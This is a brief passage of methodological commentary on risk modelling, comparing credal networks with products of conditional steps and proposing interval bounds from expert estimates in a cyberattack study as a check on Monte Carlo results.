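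Murray and colleagues agree that credal networks represent intervals cleanly, but decided against using them because the calculations can be demanding. That could be a serious problem in a large network of the kind Jackson and colleagues propose, but a product of conditional steps needs only two multiplications.

The experts in the cyberattack study gave a lowest and a highest plausible value for each parameter, so a modeller could calculate interval bounds alongside the Monte Carlo results. The modeller would first have to check that the estimates are conditional on all the earlier steps, and ask for wider ranges wherever the experts' confidence was low. Comparing the bounds with the Monte Carlo results would show how much of the simulation's precision comes from the experts' estimates and how much comes from the shape of the probability distributions and from drawing the parameters independently.
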